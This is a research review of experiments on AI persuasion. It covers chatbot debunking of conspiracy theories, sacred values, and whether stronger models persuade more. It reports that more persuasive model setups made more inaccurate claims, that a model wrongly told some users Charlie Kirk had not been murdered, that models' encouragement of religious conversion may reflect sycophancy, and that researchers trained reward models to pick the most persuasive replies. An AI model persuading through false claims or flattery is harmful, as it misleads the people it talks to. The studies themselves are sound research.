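Suppose 200 patients who used the cream got better and 100 got worse, while 100 patients without it got better and 20 got worse. Only 67% of those who used the cream improved, compared with 83% of those who didn't, but the cream can look effective because 200 is the biggest number in the table. Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that similar shortcuts would give the wrong answer, and 59% of participants got it wrong. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

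Participants also took a test of numeracy, or skill with numbers. More numerate people did better on the skin-cream problem whichever answer was correct. On the handgun problem, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when it supported the other, compared with 25 points among less numerate people. Kahan and colleagues concluded that highly numerate people put in the extra effort only when the obvious answer is unwelcome, which would mean that better reasoning makes political disagreement worse.

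### Loyalty or prior belief?

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that experiments like this have a flaw. Swapping the headings changes whether the result is politically welcome, but it also changes other things that affect reasoning, such as how well the result fits what a person already believes. Someone who has read for years that gun bans reduce crime has a good reason to doubt one study that found the opposite, whatever their friends think.

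This objection is weaker here than for many experiments, because participants only had to say what the table showed, not whether they believed it. Even so, people may sensibly check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one.

In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics, and also measured participants' prior beliefs. Participants were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics. Adjusting for prior beliefs reduced the gap only to 8 points, so political loyalty seems to have some effect of its own. But numeracy helped people equally whether or not the result was welcome, and several other teams had also failed to reproduce the original numeracy finding. Identity therefore probably distorts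 how people read evidence, but modestly, and skill with numbers doesn't seem to make the distortion worse.

### What each view predicts

If identity is the main obstacle, a debunking dialogue should change beliefs much less when believing the conspiracy theory signals membership in a group, and least among the people most attached to the theory. Arguing from a person's own values might also work better than presenting facts alone, because it makes the conclusion less threatening.

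If prior belief is the main obstacle, good evidence should work about as well on a partisan theory as on any other, and its effect should depend on how sure the person is. Suppose someone learns a fact that is four times as likely if the theory is false. By the rules of probability, a person who was 70% sure of the theory should drop to 37%, one who was 90% sure to 69%, and one who was 99% sure only to 96%.

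Researchers have tried debunking dialogues on several subjects where identity ought to matter. The table compares participants' confidence in their own version of the theory with that of a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic.

| Subject | Model | Believers in the trial | Extra fall in belief, in points | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic conspiracy theories | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,224 | 13.1 | 0.64 |
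| Fraud in the 2020 US election | GPT-4 Turbo | 515 | 4.4 | 0.24 |
| The July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 472 | 7.0 | 0.38 |
| The September 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,042 | 7.5 | 0.37 |

The 2026 replication with ordinary conspiracy theories found an effect of about 13 points. Three of the four effects here are clearly smaller, but the trials also differed in models, participants and timing, so identity isn't the only possible reason. Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on all of them, so none is an independent check on the others.

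### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are centuries old and closely tied to religion, ethnicity and prejudice, so belief in them should be hard to change. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited Americans in January 2025 who endorsed at least one of six such theories, including the idea that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Debunking dialogues with AI reduced belief about as much as they do for ordinary conspiracy theories.

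A third group read only a statement that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no evidence against it. The debunking dialogue reduced belief by 9.3 points more than this statement did. Disapproval alone therefore explains little of the effect. A wish to please the researchers also explains little, since the statement made the researchers' view just as clear as the dialogue did.

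Believers in the same theory often had very different reasons for it. The "Great Replacement" is the theory that a hidden group is deliberately replacing white populations. Of the claims participants made in support of it, 60% were each made by only one person. Even when a theory binds a group together, its members may each rely on different evidence.

Rabb and colleagues also asked people how favourably they saw Jews, from 0 to 100. On average, the dialogue made no detectable difference. But among the 266 people who had started below 50, it raised the rating by 7.3 points compared with the control group (margin of error about 4 points). The researchers had planned this comparison, which makes the result more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards. The result suggests that false beliefs support some of the prejudice, and that correcting those beliefs can reduce it slightly.

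About five weeks later, 896 participants answered again. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 after it, and was 70.3 at the follow-up, so 80% of the fall remained. But the control group's belief had also fallen by then. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the effect lasted. They used the same method as Lin and colleagues' election study, and this method can make effects look more durable than they are. When the groups were compared directly, belief was still lower after the debunking dialogue. Among people who had started out with unfavourable attitudes towards Jews, those attitudes did not differ significantly between the groups, although there were few such people.

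### The 2020 election

Belief that fraud decided the 2020 election is closer to a marker of party identity. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments before the 2024 election with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud. In the first, the model tailored its arguments either to the evidence each person had given or to both that evidence and the values the person had described earlier. A comparison group heard from a model that called the theory false but was instructed not to use evidence or reasoning.

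Both kinds of tailoring slightly reduced belief that fraud had changed the result. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief ended 3.7 points lower with fact-tailored arguments than with the bare statement, and 2.8 points lower with value-tailored ones. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance, but with effects this small, the experiment could have missed a real advantage for either. The value-tailored model could also use facts, so the result doesn't show that appeals to values work without them.

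The second experiment compared the fact-tailored dialogue with a conversation about cats and dogs, and found a similar effect of 3.6 points on belief that fraud had changed the result. Neither experiment detectably changed whether people expected a fair count in 2024. The 2024 conspiracy experiment found a larger effect, 10.6 points, among people who believed in election fraud. Part of the gap may be because Hopkins and colleagues recruited less attentive participants through Lucid. But that can't fully explain it, because the 2024 dialogues had a much larger effect on a Lucid sample. The approaching election may also have made the subject more partisan.

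Factual information may change beliefs more than this modest result suggests. In an experiment reported in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), giving Republicans a large amount of balanced information about elections substantially and lastingly increased their confidence that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free from widespread fraud.

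### Theories only a few days old

For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested debunking dialogues within days of two political shootings. The first trial began three days after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in July 2024. The second began six days after the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, in September 2025. In both trials, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to suspect a conspiracy, but the dialogue's effect on beliefs did not differ reliably between the parties.

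The dialogue also beat a list of 15 checked facts about the event, by 5.6 points in the first trial and 6.5 in the second. This is striking because little was known about the man who shot at Trump. The model used fewer facts than in conversations about older theories and relied more on questions, advice to use credible sources, and the point that missing information isn't proof of a plot. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly told people that he had not been murdered, but excluding these conversations made little difference to the immediate results.

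These are better tests of partisanship than of entrenchment, because the theories were only days old and people had hardly had time to build their lives or friendships around them. The sample also included people whose answers the screening model classed as only "maybe" conspiratorial.

The evidence on lasting effects is weaker, partly because the follow-ups asked about other events. By two months after the first trial, police had arrested a second gunman for trying to kill Trump. People who had received the earlier debunking had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden from most people. Only 270 believers took part in this follow-up, and the researchers had not preregistered the first trial.

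The follow-up to the Kirk trial was larger, with 872 believers, and preregistered. It found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a Mormon church in Michigan. Belief in popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned. The dialogues may make people a little more sceptical of the next conspiracy theory, but these trials are far from proving it.

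### Do the strongest believers move most?

*Dialogues on Democracy* reports that belief fell most among the strongest election deniers. Regression to the mean also produces this pattern. If the conversations caused it, the result would be surprising, because both theories predict that the most committed people are the hardest to persuade.

Among the people who only discussed cats and dogs, this effect shrank a 10-point difference in starting scores to about 8 points. A denier who started 20 points above another would therefore tend to fall about 4 points more without any debunking, which is as much as the debunking dialogue achieved on average.

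A fair test is whether the gap between the debunking and comparison groups grows with initial belief. In their supplementary analyses, Hopkins and colleagues found that it mostly did not. They also compared die-hard deniers with everyone else, and the two experiments had opposite results. In the first, the fact-tailored dialogue reduced die-hards' confidence in their own claim by 6.2 points and other people's by 2.8. In the second, the reductions were 2.9 and 5.2 points.

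Results from the other trials are mixed too. In the Kirk trial, the effect relative to the control group was about 1.6 points larger for every additional 10 points of initial belief. The Trump trial and the 2026 replication showed no such trend, and the antisemitism dialogues worked somewhat less well on people who believed the most antisemitic theories. Overall, strong believers seem to move about as much as moderate ones.

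That is still more than the probability example would suggest, since a person who is truly 99% sure should barely move. Many people who put the slider at 99 or 100 are probably less certain than that and are using the number to show how strongly they feel or which side they are on.

### Importance, friends and open-mindedness

How much people care about a conspiracy theory may limit persuasion more than how sure they are of it. In the 2024 experiments, the effect was only 5.8 points among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world (margin of error about 5.5 points). Costello and colleagues published this figure before they corrected their data, and it was barely statistically significant, so small changes to the sample could change that. The revised abstract still reports an effect among people with "deeply entrenched beliefs".

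In the 2026 replication, the effect was 9.8 points among people who rated their theory as very or extremely important and 14.7 points among everyone else. Costello and colleagues found no statistically significant link between importance and the size of the effect. But the difference is in the same direction as in 2024, and their results are compatible with importance substantially reducing the effect. Importance probably makes a belief harder, but not impossible, to change.

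They also asked whether people close to the participant had said they agreed with the theory, which is the closest any of these trials came to measuring social pressure. Again there was no significant trend, but the effect was 7.3 points in the quarter of people whose friends and family agreed most, compared with about 13 points overall. The question also doesn't measure how those friends and family would react to a change of mind, which matters most to Kahan's theory. A family can share a belief without caring much whether one member comes to doubt it, or can treat that doubt as a betrayal.

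People who value evidence more seem to change their beliefs more. About 12 days after the first 2024 experiment, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "what you believe to be true is more important than evidence against your beliefs". The debunking effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in open-mindedness on this scale. Changing their minds might have led people to describe themselves as more open-minded, but the debunking and control groups had similar scores, which makes this less likely. The effect was still about 12 points for people one standard deviation below the average.

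These results are evidence against the strongest version of the identity theory, on which facts cannot change beliefs that bind a group together. They fit a weaker version quite well, because the effects tend to be smaller where attachment is greater.

### Who is missing

All of these averages describe people who agreed to take a survey and then stayed to argue with a chatbot. In the Trump trial, 32 people quit the debunking group and 3 quit the group that chatted about pets, which was about half the size. The researchers counted those who quit as unchanged, so the dropouts didn't inflate the result. But there is no way to count people who would never have taken part. Rabb and colleagues note that some believers may see a debunking chatbot as part of the conspiracy.

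The participants also had little to lose, because they were anonymous and nobody they knew would find out that their rating had fallen from 90 to 75. Kahan's theory describes a habit of mind that should operate in private too, but the pressure is surely greater when other people are watching. A trial in which participants expected a close friend to see their final answer would be a much harder test. So would one that checked later whether participants had admitted their doubts to anyone.

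None of the trials specifically recruited people who lead a movement or earn their living from a conspiracy theory. Kahan's argument about incentives applies to such people in two opposing ways. An ordinary citizen can be wrong about a public question without consequence, but a leader who acts on a false belief may suffer for it, and so has more reason to want the truth. But a leader who recants in public could lose followers, income and allies, and so might accept the evidence in private and go on repeating the theory.

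## Sacred values

A person can accept every fact an opponent offers and still refuse to compromise. Someone who believes that God gave a piece of land to their people may agree that keeping it is expensive and dangerous, yet think this is irrelevant to whether they should give it up. Loyalty to a group may be part of the reason, but many people would also feel they had done wrong just by privately weighing the land against money or safety.

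Much of the research on such commitments follows the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) argue that people refuse to trade a sacred value for ordinary goods, or even to compare the two, because their community treats the value as infinitely important. Some people hold secular values sacred, such as racial equality or individual freedom.

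### Taboo trade-offs

A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, as when someone puts a price on a child's life. In a tragic trade-off, both values are sacred, as when a doctor can save only one of two children.

Tetlock and colleagues asked 228 people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny or keep the money for equipment and salaries. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 1.5 when he quickly chose to save Johnny and 3.4 when he made the same choice after long thought. But when he had to choose between Johnny and another dying boy, people were less outraged if he took his time (3.2) than if he decided quickly (4.4).

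Trying to change a sacred value through conversation is awkward because it asks people to spend time on a comparison they think nobody should make. Even reading about such comparisons can make people more determined to defend the value. In one experiment, researchers gave students from campus political groups a list of things that people might buy and sell, including votes, organs and the right to adopt a child. Mainstream liberals and conservatives who had already read the list were more inclined to campaign against selling adoption rights (about 5.6 out of 7) than those who answered before seeing it (about 4.4). These were only stated intentions, and the list may have made the threat of such sales seem more real.

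People can also accept a fact but think it wrong to act on it. Tetlock and colleagues gave participants a scenario in which an insurance executive decides whether to charge more in towns with more fires and burglaries. When the riskier towns were mostly Black, liberal participants were especially opposed to higher prices there. They were no more likely than others to dispute the statistics, but they thought the company should not use the figures even if accurate, so better evidence about the risks would not have answered their objection.

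Opposition to a taboo trade-off can still soften. Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog summary of other work by Tetlock, reports that 90% of people surveyed opposed markets in organs and in babies for adoption. Many worried that the rich would get all the organs or that poor people would sell theirs out of desperation. When Tetlock asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a high guaranteed income and that all other methods had failed, 60% were still opposed. If both figures cover everyone surveyed, about a third of the opponents objected mainly to the consequences. Some of the rest may not have believed that the safeguards would work.

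Describing a trade differently can also make it acceptable. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. For example, the hospital administrator could say that the million dollars would buy equipment that saves other children, which would make the choice one between lives.

Politicians may lose support by publicly presenting a moral issue as a complex choice between legitimate values. In a study that Bet On It also describes, politicians who presented abortion this way lost trust on their own side and gained little approval from the other. They did better only with people who were deeply ambivalent.

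### Offers of money and offers of recognition

Most of Tetlock's participants judged imaginary cases that did not affect them. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people with much more at stake in a real dispute: Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad.

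All the participants opposed compromise on the issue they were asked about. The researchers classed the issue as sacred for those who also rejected any trade, however much it would benefit their people. They then randomly assigned each participant to judge a basic peace deal, the same deal with an added material benefit, or the same deal with a symbolic concession from the other side. Each group took part in two experiments, and the table gives one set of deals per group.

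| People surveyed | Held the issue sacred | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 601 Israeli settlers | 46% | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |
| 535 Palestinian refugees | About 80% | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU give Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
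| 719 Palestinian students | 54% | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The material benefit reduced opposition among people who did not hold the issue sacred, as an economist would expect, but it increased anger and support for violent opposition to the deal among those who did. In some versions the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, so the insult of being offered cash can't fully explain the result.

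Symbolic concessions instead softened the reactions of people with sacred values. Compared with the basic deal, they roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by three-quarters, though the evidence that their average support for violence fell was weaker. The concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so they probably worked by showing respect or sharing the loss more fairly.

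The deals were hypothetical, so nobody had to leave home or give up a claim. The experiments also measured opposition to a deal, and people can accept a compromise without changing their sacred value. A refugee who becomes less angry after an Israeli concession may still believe in the right of return as firmly as before.

### Rules instead of costs and benefits

One explanation for these results is that people treat a sacred value as a rule and don't weigh it. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* gives the example of people who don't drink and so never have to ask themselves whether they have had enough. Hanselmann and Tanner's *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* similarly proposes that sacred values can make a choice easier by ruling out some comparisons.

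In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) looked for signs of such rules in the brain. They recruited 43 adults and scanned 32 of them while they read statements such as "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You believe in God". Participants then chose between each statement and its opposite. Later, outside the scanner, they learned that they could sell their answers. For each one, they could name a price between $1 and $100 or refuse to sell. If a dice roll was above their price, they sold the answer and had to sign a document stating the opposite. The researchers classed the answers that people refused to sell as sacred.

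The left temporoparietal junction and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex were more active when people read statements about values they later refused to sell. Earlier research had linked the first region to judgements of right and wrong and the second to recalling rules. Some regions linked to weighing costs and benefits were more active for values people were willing to sell. When asked months later how they had decided, participants said "right and wrong" for 73% of their sacred choices (the values they had refused to sell) and 28% of the others.

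The brain scans are only suggestive, because each of these regions has several functions. For example, the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex also helps with language, so activity there doesn't prove that someone is following a rule. Two other regions that usually respond to value showed no clear difference.

The auction was also a weak test of whether people would give up what they held sacred. Signing the document wasn't binding, so people could sell an answer without changing their behaviour. Refusing to sell also cost them little, because the researchers paid each person the average across all 62 answers, and selling one more could add at most about $1.60. Berns and colleagues argue that a higher limit would have made little difference, because few people asked for prices near $100, but this is weak evidence of what someone would do for a life-changing sum.

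*Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* describes a study of about 30 supporters of an Al Qaeda associate. They said they were more willing to fight and die for their sacred values than for their other values (6.6 against 3.8 out of 7). When they considered sacred values, they answered faster and brain regions involved in deliberation were less active. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of this field, cautions that researchers chose such samples for their extreme views, so the results may not apply to other people.

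In both studies, most of the values people held sacred were still the same at least six months later. Neither study tested whether arguments could change them, so the results show only that such values are stable when left alone.

### Sacred value or bargaining position?

A negotiator who says that Jerusalem has no price may be holding out for a better offer. Gibson, in *Making Sense of the Sacred*, describes negotiators who deny that sacred values exist and think anyone will trade if the incentives are right. Even Tetlock and colleagues note that people's choices may not match their declarations. In the auction, people sold their answers more often than they had said they would when asked a hypothetical question earlier. But that question was about giving up a belief or practice for life, while the auction only involved signing a piece of paper.

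If the settlers and Palestinians had only been bargaining, a larger offer should not have made them angrier. They also had little to gain from bluffing in a survey about imaginary deals. These results are good evidence that many people who say they will never trade are sincere, although some could still accept a deal if it were real.

It is harder to tell whether leaders hold a value sacred, because their public statements are part of the negotiation. Ginges and colleagues quote a 2006 interview with Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, who said that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948, "then we can talk about negotiating over our right of return". Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it had recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. Each man may have held a sacred value that the other side had to respect before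 he could discuss anything else, or he may simply have wanted recognition as a first concession.

### Dividing a claim to holy land

Suppose a settler says their people must never give up a certain hill. The settler might have a historical reason (an ancient king built a shrine there), a practical one (an enemy on the hill could shell the town below) and a sacred one (God gave the land to their people, who have no right to sign it away).

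An AI could challenge the historical and practical claims much as it challenges a conspiracy theory. It could describe excavations that place the shrine elsewhere, or explain that modern rockets can reach the town without the hill. If the evidence is good, the settler may well become less sure of both claims, as many conspiracy believers did in the experiments by Costello and colleagues.

The effect of the evidence depends on how the settler's reasons are connected. If the divine promise is enough by itself, the settler loses two supporting arguments and still won't give up the hill. But if the hill is holy only because of the shrine, evidence that the shrine stood elsewhere could make this hill negotiable. The settler would still believe that nobody may trade holy ground but would apply that rule to a different place, so evidence can change how people apply a sacred commitment even when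 they keep it.

Even the historical argument may cause offence. In another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, fundamentalist Christians considered claims like "Jesus would have had a different personality if Joseph had left Mary". These claims made them much angrier than the same reasoning about ordinary people, and afterwards they were especially likely to say they would do more for religious causes. A settler might respond the same way to an archaeologist's doubts about the shrine.

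The AI could also try to present the question as a tragic trade-off by pointing out that holding the hill leads to deaths, since the settler considers lives sacred too. Tetlock's work on reframing suggests that this might help. But the promise of a life free from war backfired among settlers with sacred values, even though it also set lives against the commitment, possibly because it was offered in exchange for compromise and combined safety with prosperity. People might react differently if they noticed the conflict between their own values without being offered a deal, but these experiments did not test that.

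Symbolic concessions had better results, but an AI can't make one on behalf of the settler's opponents. It could help a government work out which apology or act of recognition would matter to the other side, but the government would still have to offer it.

Many people who defend a cause in absolute terms may also be more flexible than they sound. Just over half of the settlers opposed giving up land but did not rule it out entirely. Evidence about security or the likely results of a deal could directly affect these settlers' decisions.

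### AI conversations about values and faith

No published trial appears to have tested an AI dialogue on people chosen because they hold a value sacred. The experiments on moral judgements did not select people this way. Such a trial would need to measure people's factual beliefs separately from their willingness to trade the value for something else, because their beliefs could change a great deal without making them more willing to trade.

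*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios (2025)* comes somewhat closer to testing sacred values. In it, 336 people discussed defence spending with chatbots that argued from political values. The chatbots changed attitudes overall, but people with moderate views seemed easier to convince, and some with more extreme views seemed to become more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them. The researchers drew this contrast from reading the conversations and call it exploratory. People can also hold strong opinions on defence spending without treating them as sacred.

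AI has also helped people on opposite sides of a conflict over sacred values reach agreement. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes work with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. With the help of language models, the participants produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of each side supported. The study did not test persuasion, and people who already work for peace are probably more open to compromise than most.

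Religious conversion would be a more direct test, but research so far covers only the models' replies. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with messages from a simulated user who described belonging to one religion all their life and now feeling drawn to another. The messages covered every pairing of 14 religious and non-religious identities, in both directions. Another model rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

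Every model favoured some changes of faith over others. On average, the models supported joining the Catholic Church more than leaving it, but supported leaving Jehovah's Witnesses more than joining. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion, while the others tended to encourage it. The encouragement may partly be sycophancy, since the user had already expressed an interest in changing. No believers took part as users, so the results don't show whether such advice changes anyone's faith, especially if they don't want to leave it.

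## Whether more capable models persuade more

Most of these experiments used AI models from 2024 and 2025, and future models could be far more capable. They might have more knowledge than any human expert, construct arguments faster, or better understand the person they are talking to. Greater knowledge matters most when someone is wrong about a fact, and speed lets a model answer every objection within seconds. Understanding the person might help most with values, since a model could identify a conflict between two things someone cares about and raise it without causing offence.

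### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested which features of a model affect how persuasive it is. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The paper reports 76,977 participants. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives the number as more than 42,000, perhaps because many people had more than one conversation.

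Each model was instructed to argue for a particular position, and people rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the AI shifted opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much various changes added to that shift.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
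|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Training the model with ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
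| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains were modest. If the overall trend held, a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the leading models of early 2025 would shift opinions by another 3.2 points. The trend was clearest among open models that the researchers had trained to converse in the same way. Among models from the big developers, which each use their own post-training methods, size was not reliably related to persuasiveness.

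Computing power is only a rough measure of capability, though, and post-training can matter more. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so OpenAI's changes to post-training most likely explain why the newer one was more persuasive. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which is probably a much larger model.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training models specifically for persuasion. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies by how far they would likely move the listener. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small version of Llama, an open model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive AI therefore doesn't need the largest model. Training models to copy 9,000 of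 the most successful conversations made no detectable difference.

No form of personalisation increased persuasion by as much as one point, even when the AI knew the person's opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts about them, such as their age and party.

The researchers also told the models to use one of eight persuasion strategies. Concentrating on facts worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction, and so did moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values.

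### More claims, but less accurate ones

AI models seem to persuade partly by making many factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions of the AI. The researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so part of the effect may come from something that accompanies it, such as seeming well informed.

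Many of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An automated check rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when models were told to concentrate on facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o and, in one experiment, from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

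The model may make false claims because it produces so many facts: once it has used up its best evidence, it may start to offer worse. To test whether falsehoods help, the researchers told one version of Llama to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. However, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment barely tested the idea. The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories are better evidence that falsehoods can help, because telling the model to be accurate greatly weakened its case for a false theory.

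A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. That is similar to the one third that Lin and colleagues estimated for ratings of American presidential candidates, and much less than remained in the 2024 conspiracy experiment.

### AI against expert humans

Until recently, AI seemed to be about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared the two directly. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

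This average combined very different studies. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, where writing quickly is no advantage. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for the model and the subject, conversation favoured AI much more than single messages did. But the same analysis implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe and suggests that 12 results were too few to separate the effects of model, subject and format.

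Several of the researchers behind the 2025 experiments then ran new ones that gave humans a much better chance of matching AI at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants discussed one of ten policy proposals by text with either a human or an AI, without being told which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

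| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They still clearly lost to the AI. The highest of 318 estimates for individual humans was 9.9 points, compared with about 14 for the AI.

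The AI also won over more opponents. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Many of these opponents may not have held their opinion firmly, since the topics were ordinary policy questions. The AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

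The researchers coached debaters by letting them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards the debaters made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. In an analysis comparing each group with the AI from its own experiment, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after.

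Limiting the AI's speed and length did much more to close the gap. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a margin of error of less than 2 points. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

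The AI therefore seems to have won mainly because it could say more in the time. It was no better than a good debater at choosing which 50 words to send, and may have been slightly worse, since its conversations averaged 6.4 turns while those of the coached debaters averaged only 4.7. Its wider knowledge may have helped little because the debaters had prepared the same ten topics for about 16 hours. They would probably have done much worse on a subject they had never studied.

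Human advisers might also match the AI's volume if they had time to prepare. The researchers disabled copy and paste and did not let the humans type while waiting for a reply, so they had to write everything during the conversation. The AI's speed would have been much less of an advantage against a team that could send a long briefing written the week before.

### The donation test

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about an unrelated topic, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and Claude had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve.

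Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The donations were real behaviour, but the stakes were tiny and people were giving away money they had only just received. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the experiment substantially overstates its results because such small sums may reveal little about ordinary donations. The canvassers also had to type their appeals, which may not suit people used to talking.

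The effects on both opinions and donations mostly wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 people from the policy experiments who replied, usually about ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. When people from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, those who had talked to the AI or a canvasser did not give detectably more than the control group.

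### Debunking with older and newer models

GPT-5.2 seems to debunk conspiracy theories about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did. Its effect of about 13 points falls between the two results published in 2024.

This comparison isn't controlled, because for the later experiment Costello and colleagues also balanced the sample by party, used a looser definition of a conspiracy theory and changed how the model summarised people's beliefs. Results from experiments with GPT-4 models also range from about 11 points to 17, so a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed. The team had planned to compare several weaker models with GPT-4 directly, but it ran those versions only as a small pilot and left them out of its analyses.

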